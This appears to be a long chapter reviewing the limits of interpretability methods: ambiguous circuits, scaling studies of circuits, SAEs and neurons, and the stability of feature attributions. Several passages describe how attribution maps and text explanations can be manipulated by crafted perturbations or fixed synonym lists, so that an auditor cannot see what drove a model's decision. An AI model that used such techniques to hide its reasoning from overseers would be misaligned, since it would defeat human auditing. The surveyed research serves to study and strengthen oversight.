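Hadad and colleagues report that even infinitesimal changes to the input can break circuits found by sampling. They worked with image models of the kind used to test verification software. A language model would be much harder to certify because verification has to account for every unit in both copies of the network. Most vectors in a continuous region around a text would also correspond to no words, so a circuit could fail the test on inputs that will never occur.

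A certificate that a circuit matches the network does not rule out other circuits that also match it. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two yes/no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. The network combines the components with exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The first component computes $x_2$, the second and third both compute $x_1$, the fourth and fifth both compute $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the sixth is always 0.

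Two equal values cancel, so the second component cancels the third, the fourth cancels the fifth, and the output is always $x_2$. The first component alone is a perfect circuit. The second and fourth together also form one, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. In all, five different circuits reproduce the network on every input and contain no unnecessary components.

The two circuits explain the network differently. Suppose $x_1$ is the applicant's sex and $x_2$ is whether her income is above a threshold. The first circuit uses only income, while the second computes with the applicant's sex and then cancels it out. An auditor checking whether the network processes sex would reach opposite conclusions from the two circuits, even though both pass every test of their outputs. Preferring the smallest circuit would select the first, but finding the smallest circuit is one of the hard problems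 above, and in this case the result would be misleading because the full network does compute with $x_1$. Disabling the second component alone would make the output depend on sex.

The interpretation of a circuit is also ambiguous. Even after researchers have settled on one algorithm to describe the network, several parts of the network's activations can each match that algorithm with a perfect score on the usual intervention test.

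*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that the same behaviour of a language model can yield several distinct circuits, depending on how the researcher carries out the analysis, and calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. The backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest that large language models have the redundancy that makes this possible.

The existence of several circuits that fit equally well is a more serious problem for some purposes than for others. An engineer who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour can use any circuit that makes this possible, and may not care that others would work too. One circuit that fits is not enough evidence for a court that wants to know on what grounds a model rejected someone. The court would also need to know whether other circuits that fit equally well point to different grounds.

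## Experiments that apply the same methods to small and large models

The hardness theorems concern worst-case networks, and trained language models may be much easier to explain. Researchers have tested this by applying methods that worked on small models to larger ones, in studies of circuits, SAEs and single neurons. In most of these studies, they could run the method on the large model but understood only part of the output.

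### Circuits in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 attention heads, or 5,120 heads in all, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

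Lieberum and colleagues needed a large model because smaller ones could not answer multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of the right answer. Versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, which is about chance with four options, while the full model scored 68%. The 7-billion version reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, so it apparently had some of the knowledge but could not connect an answer to its letter. The researchers studied only this connecting step and did not examine how Chinchilla determines which answer is right.

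Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so a single multiplication gives its direct contribution to the final scores:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{RMS_p}\, W_U f(p)$$

Here $f(p)$ is the component's output on prompt $p$, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last list of numbers into token scores, and $RMS_p$ is the factor by which the model normalises that list. One forward pass gives this value for all 5,200 heads and feed-forward blocks, whereas patching them one at a time would take 5,200 runs. On 128 questions from six subjects in which Chinchilla does well, 45 components made up 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers inserted the activations of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model recovered most of its accuracy on the first question.

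The techniques transferred to a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. However, the two components with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller effect when Lieberum and colleagues patched them individually, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this.

Explaining what the components do was harder. One group, the "correct letter" heads, looks back from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copies it to the output. A head determines where to look by comparing a vector from the current token (the query) with a vector from each earlier token (the key). The researchers found that they could compress these vectors to three dimensions without reducing performance on the questions, and guessed that the three dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item".

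Lieberum and colleagues tested whether the heads use only list position by replacing the labels A, B, C and D with random capital letters. The compressed vectors then recovered only a third to a half of the effect on the model's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the right answer. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. Changing the punctuation between the options had no significant effect. The heads therefore seem to use list position together with something specific to the letters A to D, so the seven researchers had a partial account of one step in one task. They expected the gap to matter for odd inputs, such as a question with the labels 1, 2, C and D.

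### The same circuits at different sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared Pythia models, which differ mainly in size. These models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and each is available in 154 versions saved during training. The researchers looked for circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, 40 times the size of the smallest. The four tasks were the Mary and John sentence, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, matching a verb to its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

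For each model, they estimated each connection's importance with a method related to attribution patching that uses the path from integrated gradients. They then searched for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance while the rest of the network received activations from a different prompt.

The same types of heads appeared in small and large models after similar amounts of training. For example, the heads that copy the remaining name in the Mary and John task emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Later in training, individual heads sometimes stopped performing their function and others started performing it, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. An auditor's list of the heads that matter might therefore be out of date after further training, while a description of the algorithm could still be right.

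Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The researchers held faithfulness at 80% and let circuit size vary, so any added difficulty would show up as a larger circuit. Even when models use similar algorithms, the same kind of component can have different effects. For example, some attention heads lower the score of a repeated name, which is the right answer in GPT-2 small but the wrong one in the Pythia models.

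The results probably make the method look better than it is, because Tigges, Hanna and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and all but the weakest models ended up performing about equally well. Research on small models seems a reasonable guide to how large models do such tasks, but it helps much less with abilities that small models lack, such as Chinchilla's ability to pick the correct letter in multiple-choice exam questions.

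Even in this study, the researchers left the 6.9-billion- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the search for circuits because of the computation needed to analyse so many saved versions.

### Dictionaries with millions of features

In 2024, researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI went from training SAEs on small models to training them on their companies' commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

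A bigger dictionary helped less than its size suggests. In the largest, which had 34 million features, about 65% of the features never became active on a large sample of text, compared with about 2% in the smallest. The largest dictionary also lacked features for some concepts that the model clearly had. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing, which is a problem for auditors because the behaviour they are looking for may be rare.

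Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. They kept most of the features in use, partly by fixing the number that can be active at once. To measure what the dictionary missed, they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation. An auditor who read only the dictionary would in effect be studying a weaker model than GPT-4. OpenAI's researchers thought a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features.

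One person spending a minute on each of the 16 million features would need about 130 working years to check the labels.

An SAE on one layer shows which features are active, but not how they lead to the output. In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs to trace that path. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained 30 million features to stand in for the model's feed-forward blocks, then graphed which features increased or reduced others for a given prompt. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph leads from "Dallas" to features for Texas and then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

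Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. A person needs a few hours to understand a graph even for a prompt of tens of words, and the loan application has 500 tokens. Each graph also treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it cannot explain a decision that depends on why a head attended to one word rather than another.

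### Asking people whether larger models are easier to read

Larger models might still be easier to understand if they learned cleaner concepts. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on image models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed participants images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly. The participants then saw two new images and had to say which one activates the unit strongly. If people can see what a unit responds to, they should usually choose correctly.

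The study compared nine models that differed in design, size and amount of training data. It found that larger models and larger datasets did not improve interpretability, and that none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. An advantage of the test is that it counts correct predictions rather than asking people whether they feel they understand a unit. However, it does not cover language models or units whose meaning appears only in combination with others.

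### The dispute over neurons

A dispute in late 2026 began with GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Researchers of the 2010s often studied neurons, the individual units in a network's layers. In a language model, a neuron is a unit in a feed-forward block. It computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the residual stream. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, so researchers came to favour superposition as the explanation and SAEs as the remedy.

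In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability startup Goodfire argued that this had been a misdiagnosis. As a researcher at OpenAI, he had helped find the examples in InceptionV1 that made superposition persuasive. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers different explanations for them. The most famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article on the essay, Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape common to both. In another example, a circuit seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could retrieve it, but Cammarata now finds that no later neuron reads that combination.

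He also retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99–100% are in the retrained network.

In the more informative experiment, Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the cause, a network with too few neurons should have neurons that each respond to unrelated concepts. Cammarata found instead that neurons in small versions covered broader concepts. One neuron might respond to all cars, while a larger version had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

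This is good evidence against superposition in one family of image models. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did store unrelated features in overlapping directions, so superposition is possible, but how often training produces it remains an open question. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants also found newer models no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which seems to conflict with Cammarata's claim that newer architectures are more readable. The two findings may both be right, because Cammarata changed only the architecture of one network, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues compared models that differed in many ways at once.

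For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign (a "pole") separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says he found similar results in models with trillions of parameters.

These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and treats the result as an orderly extension of one job, though a stricter judge might count two. He acknowledges that the percentages vary with such choices and with how many weak activations one includes, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

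### Tests of the neuron claim

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), quantifies the claim more precisely. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

The researchers first asked how many neurons matter at any moment. They removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts on each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss was 2 before the removal, for example, the typical probability of the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to about 12.8%.

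Tigges, Kowal and colleagues report that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, which is the reason for describing only a neuron's strong activations. They looked at which earlier neurons drive each strong activation and which later neurons use it, and grouped the activations into "modes" that do the same job. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the others. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

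AI agents then described each neuron in plain English. This idea goes back to a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, in which GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron, wrote an explanation, and then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The project scored each explanation by how closely the predicted activations matched the real ones. Cammarata says that only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

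The new descriptions did far better on three tests. A judge model that read a description could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Disabling a neuron and substituting activations predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage, though only where the neuron fires strongly. A model could also use the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

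The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires on passages about Colorado, the word "Colorado" is enough to tell them from a random recipe or football report, but perhaps not from passages about Utah. The same accuracy could also produce mostly false flags in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a hundred, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on those passages and on the rest. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one flag in six would be right. The 73% is harder to achieve by naming a topic, since the predicted activations have to be close enough, token by token, to replace the neuron's real ones.

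An average loss can also hide rare failures. A rise of 2.9% over a large body of text could come from a large change on a few unusual documents and none on the rest. If the bank's model used many weak activations to handle applicants with unusual immigration papers, removing those activations might reverse its decisions on these applicants while hardly affecting the average loss.

The result on sparsity comes from one model, and inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tried it on 23. The group, which was posting for the first time on the forum LessWrong, took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed budget and measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needs rose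 sharply, as it did in the other families of models without experts:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

For someone who wants to follow what a model does, the number of neurons matters more than the share, because looking at each of the 286,000 neurons for one second would take about 79 hours for a single token.

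inneratom-ai also questioned how representative Goodfire's figure is of its own model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire's researchers left it untouched. Counting the shared expert, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, more than twice the 7.8% that the headline figure implies. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same budget. That is still a small share, so the criticism weakens Goodfire's number without overturning the finding.

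Another objection is that expert neurons may look selective partly because they receive only the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

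Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, provided independent support for neurons as units of analysis in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist, so its effect is consistent even though the questions seem unrelated.

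Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This bears directly on superposition because a neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, so one that served two unrelated concepts should often add something of both. Shone and Dunlap also partly confirmed one of the old objections, that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a person could read the fact from them, but only by reading many of them together.

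Other experts were less convinced that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* gives three reactions from the MIT Technology Review article, which appeared before the companion paper. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had worked on the Chinchilla study, found it interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field. The November experiments partly address Potts's criticism, because they test predictions that could have failed. Hilton's objection still stands, since even a label for every neuron would not explain how hundreds of thousands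 of them combine to produce one word. Cammarata himself said that how much combinations matter is still an open question.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells interpretability products. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest makes outside replication more valuable, though it is not evidence that the results are wrong. Outsiders can attempt replication on the Qwen models, which are open, but not on the strongest closed models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, regrets that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques apply to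 models with unpublished architectures, but thinks it fairly reasonable to expect some of the work to transfer.

### Research by AI agents

The estimates of human time above assume that people do the reading, but in 2026 AI agents can do much of the reading and the experiments. Elie, who says in *J-space, open models* that he is no expert in interpretability, had an idea for extending a paper by Anthropic. He discussed it with the model Fable and let it run the experiments almost autonomously on a computing cluster. This produced six studies of open models, on questions such as how a particular internal structure changes with model size and when it forms during training. He writes that he would never have had the time to do the work himself.

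With agents, researchers can also examine every unit of a model. *Neuron Persona Library* tested all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B by pushing each one up and then down and asking the model "Who are you?" each time. This produced almost 1.9 million replies, including retries. In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned all the labels.

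Agents have cut the time it takes to produce an explanation by far more than the time it takes to find out whether it is true. Checking is the human work that remains, and people may skip it. The library's makers state that no human has checked the labels. They also warn that under strong pushes, regrouping the prompts into different batches is enough to change about a third of the replies, although 536 of 580 clear personas appeared again in three different groupings. Elie spent some time understanding his results, but he doubts that his experimental design would make complete sense to an expert.

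### Four ways of failing to scale

The four parts of scalability can fail separately, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

**Computation** is the most straightforward problem, because more money or a better algorithm can solve it. Lieberum and colleagues avoided thousands of runs by using one multiplication per component. SAEs can still require a prohibitive amount of computation. Anthropic's researchers expected that finding all the features of Claude 3 Sonnet with their method would take far more computation than training the model had.

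Human attention runs short even when computation is plentiful. Anthropic can generate an attribution graph much faster than a person can understand it, so more processors would only add to the backlog of graphs to be interpreted. Agents help, provided that someone can verify a sample of their work.

**Coverage** can be poor even if every individual explanation is correct. The Chinchilla circuit leaves out how the model knows the answer, and the neuron studies leave out the attention heads. How much this matters depends on the purpose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text without first explaining the rest of the model. The neurons worked better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An engineer who wants to rule out a hidden behaviour does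 need to explain the rest, because the behaviour could be in the part that the method misses.

An unfaithful explanation is the easiest failure to overlook, because the method still runs and returns something readable. Lieberum and colleagues' first explanation of the "correct letter" heads passed their tests on questions with the options A to D. They discovered it was incomplete only because they then changed the letters.

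## Tests that change the input slightly and compare attributions

Lieberum and colleagues found the gap in their Chinchilla explanation by changing the answer labels, which changed how the model behaved. Stability tests instead change the input so slightly that the model's output stays the same, then check whether the attribution does too. Testers need a way to compare two explanations but do not need to know the right one, so they can run these tests on almost any model. However, if the explanations differ, the test does not show which is wrong, or whether either is.

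### The steps of a test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an attribution method is stable for the loan model. She chooses one application and computes its attribution scores. She then decides which changes count as small, such as a slightly different income in a table, a little noise in a photo, or a synonym in a letter. She makes altered versions of the application, discards any that change the model's decision, and measures how much the scores for the rest differ from the original scores.

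The result depends heavily on what the tester counts as the same decision. If only the label has to match, a model whose confidence in "rejected" drops from 99% to 51% still passes, although it has clearly reacted to the change.

The result also depends on how the tester alters the input. Random changes show how much the attributions shift by accident, while a search for the most disruptive change shows how much someone could shift them deliberately. The search usually gives a much worse stability score.

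LIME and sampled SHAP vary from run to run, so the tester should first rerun them on the unchanged application and then count only attribution changes larger than that variation.

### Measures of change

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the list of scores that a method gives for input $x$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the scores by the change in the input and look for the largest ratio near $x$:

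$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert \Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

A local Lipschitz estimate of 100 means that the scores moved 100 times as far as the input. Nobody can try every $x'$, so the researchers used a search program to try up to 200 altered inputs, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. The true maximum may therefore be higher than the estimate. For categorical data, where a tiny change makes no sense, they compared each example with similar real ones. They say no single value is ideal and use the estimate only to compare methods.

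Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and take the largest change in the scores within a fixed distance $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\rVert$$

This maximum sensitivity is finite if the scores are bounded, whereas the Lipschitz ratio can grow without limit when the scores jump. Maximum sensitivity depends on $r$, so two results are comparable only if they use the same $r$.

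Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use percentage changes, so that they can compare methods whose scores have very different sizes:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\bigl\lVert \bigl(\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\bigr)/\Phi(x)\bigr\rVert}{\max\bigl(D(x,x'),\,\epsilon_{\min}\bigr)}$$

The maximum covers nearby inputs with the same predicted label, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. $D$ is the percentage change in the input for relative input stability, the percentage change in the model's activations for relative representation stability, and the plain change in the model's logits for relative output stability. Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable explanation.

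Many users look only at the order of the scores. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that are still among the top $k$ after the change. Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order. If $d_i$ is the number of places that feature $i$ moves in a list of $n$ features without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation is 1 if the order stays the same, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if the order reverses. Pearson's correlation has the same range but uses the scores themselves.

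### One example, two verdicts

Suppose a bank considers only the larger of a couple's two incomes, so that $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$. One couple has incomes of 1.00 and 0.99 and another has 0.99 and 1.00. The output is 1.00 for both.

The gradient is (1, 0) for the first couple, because only a change in the larger income has any effect, and (0, 1) for the second. Shapley values with a baseline of zero differ only slightly between the couples. For the first couple, $x_1$ adds 1.00 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, which averages 0.505. $x_2$ adds 0.99 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages 0.495. For the second couple, the shares are swapped.

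| | Gradient | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | (1, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) |
| Scores at (0.99, 1.00) | (0, 1) | (0.495, 0.505) |
| Distance between the scores | 1.414 | 0.014 |
| That distance divided by the distance between the inputs | 100 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | −1 | −1 |

If the incomes in each couple differed by 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the ratio for the gradient would be 10,000, although the gradient's scores would still change by 1.414. This is why Yeh and colleagues avoid the ratio.

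The gradient looks 100 times less stable than the Shapley values when measured by distance, but equally unstable when measured by rank. With either method, if the bank's letter named only the most important income, it would name a different partner for each couple. In the Shapley case, the problem is the letter, because it would single out one income when the two are almost equally important.

The stability scores can't show which explanation is better, because that depends on what the couple wants to know. If they ask what a very small raise would do, the gradient is right for both couples, and it changes between them because the bank's rule switches from one income to the other. If they ask how to divide the credit for the whole score, the Shapley values give a sensible answer, but they wrongly suggest that a small raise for either partner would help. Neither explanation shows that the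 score would have been at least 0.99 if either partner had earned nothing.

### Small changes to images

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photo of a dog so slightly that most people would not notice. The probability a standard image classifier gave the dog's breed barely changed, from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient maps looked remarkably different. However, this was the worst case a search found for one photo, and the search was too slow to repeat on many large images.

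In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its value for a reference image. They used 512 photos that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, had labelled correctly. When they randomly made each pixel brighter or darker by 8 levels out of 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each method.

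That figure overstates the visible effect of random noise. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a map can highlight one instead of another and still point to the same object. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves report that random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps.

To alter the attribution map deliberately, a program adjusted all the pixels in 300 small steps, each in the direction that would change the map most, and never moved any pixel by more than the permitted amount. It then selected the version whose map had changed most, considering only those that kept the original label. One variant lowered the scores of the top pixels and another shifted the map's centre of mass. Both were far more effective than random noise at altering the map, and neither changed the model's confidence significantly. A third variant moved the focus of the maps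 for a photo of a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

The number of pixels helps explain the gap between the effects of random and deliberate changes. In a simple model that applies a smooth function to a weighted sum of the pixels, the relative change in the gradient is proportional to the change in that sum. Random pixel changes mostly cancel out, but deliberate ones can all shift the sum in the same direction. If $d$ pixels have equal weights, the deliberate change in the sum is about $\sqrt d$ times as large as a typical random one, or over 200 times for an image of 50,000 pixels. This would also alter the simple model's prediction. In deeper networks, however, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that most affects the map is often nearly perpendicular to the one that most affects the prediction, so a program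 can change one without the other.

They found a similar gap with influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it most. On 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, random noise lowered the rank correlation of the training examples only to about 0.8. After a deliberate change of 8 levels, an average of only two of the five most influential examples remained in the top five, and the influences before and after were essentially uncorrelated.

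### Synonyms and paraphrases

A tester cannot make a word 1% different, so tests on text usually replace words with synonyms. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, looked for substitutes among the 50 nearest words in a table of synonyms, required the same part of speech, and kept only sentences with an unchanged label. At each step they chose the version with the most altered scores, and they compared this with a random choice among the versions that met the same conditions. The models were classifiers built on small language models of the BERT family. These are the average rank correlations for integrated gradients on sentences from film reviews:

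| Model | Under 10% of words changed: chosen | Under 10%: random | 40–50% changed: chosen | 40–50%: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| BERT, trained to resist attacks | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Replacing words with random synonyms therefore accounts for much of the change in the attributions. The true average correlations may be even lower, since Sinha and colleagues counted every negative correlation as zero.

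The substitutions preserved the label but not the model's confidence. When "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick", confidence that the review was negative fell from 0.98 to 0.57, so a faithful explanation could well change too. The results for RoBERTa are more convincing because its average confidence stayed at 0.98 even after four substitutions.

Some of the substitutes are not really synonyms. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) ran a similar search on five datasets and six types of model. In its most striking example, the correlation between the attribution scores fell to −0.07, while the model's confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. But one of the changes replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", which changed the meaning of the news story. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) gives a rough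 idea of how common such mistakes are. Its synonym test changed 1.6 words on average and succeeded 67.1% of the time, but it altered the meaning of 5.6% of the samples and the predicted label of 9.0%.

Ivankay and colleagues also showed that an attacker does not need access to the model. They compiled a fixed list of the most effective replacements from half of their data, such as "film" to "cine" and "workers" to "labourers", and applied it to the other half. This lowered the correlations without querying the model, though by less than a search tailored to each text. Someone who wanted to hide the reasons for a decision could apply such a list by hand.

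### Attributions for large language models

The models in these experiments only classify text. When a large language model generates text, each new token can have its own attribution, and the prompt may contain instructions, retrieved documents and a long conversation. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repetition in such prompts is a major cause of unstable attributions. When two passages contain the same fact, rewording or reordering them can shift the attribution from one to the other without changing the output.

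Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, report that existing methods are unstable when a sentence's grammar or the settings for generating text change. Their method multiplies a score for how information flows to the new token by a combination of two other scores. One measures curvature, which can register an influence where the gradient is zero, and the other measures how much the prediction changes when the word is hidden. They found it more stable than existing methods on four open models, GPT-J, LLaMA, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5, all of which are well behind the models of late 2026.

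Tests are more informative when they use texts for which the right attribution is known. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) uses conversations in which a model gave an unsafe answer, and the task is to find the turns that led to it. The researchers paraphrased each of the user's turns but kept the model's replies and the labels for the responsible turns. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged turns that are correct with the share of responsible turns that are found, dropped from 61.9 to 46.9. The score for locating the exact passages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. If the paraphrases kept the meaning, the 15-point drop in F1 is a loss of accuracy and not just a change of explanation.

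Some of this work uses "stability" to describe the model's prediction rather than the attribution scores. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) calls an attribution stable if the prediction rarely changes when a few more features are added to those it selects. For example, if an attribution selects income and debt as the features that decided the application, restoring the applicant's age should not reverse the result. LIME and SHAP explanations that look very similar can differ greatly in this kind of stability, so agreement between two methods does not guarantee it.

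### Whether an unstable model should have stable explanations

A faithful explanation of an unstable model should itself be unstable. Ghorbani and colleagues write that, in their own results, the gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and that the network is fragile rather than the method.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. An engineer looking for faults wants to see every influence, including background noise that affects the output for one photo but not for a nearly identical one. Someone who uses the model to learn about the world, for example which symptoms indicate a disease, wants only the influences that persist across similar inputs, and may need explanations that are more stable than the model. Like the engineer, the rejected applicant needs to see every influence,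 because she wants to know what decided her own case.

Agarwal and colleagues answer the objection with better measures. They trained a small network on two rings of points and found that some altered inputs kept their label even though their activations had moved close to those of the other class. An explanation should be free to change in such cases. Relative representation stability allows for this by dividing the change in the attribution scores by the change in the activations, so a method gets a bad result only if its scores change much more than the activations do.

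They applied their measures to seven methods, including randomly assigned scores as a control, on three tables of data about borrowers, defendants and incomes. From each table they took 100 people's records and altered each record 50 times. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best.

However, activations are an imperfect stand-in for reasoning. They can change without affecting the output, and the measure then fails to penalize an explanation that changed when it should not have. This could happen often in language models, since *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found that small changes to a prompt altered the activations of randomly chosen features by about 122% on average. Relative output stability uses outputs instead of activations, but it can't detect when a model reaches the same output in a different way. In the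 example of the couples, the output does not change, so the result depends entirely on the arbitrary constant $\epsilon_{\min}$.

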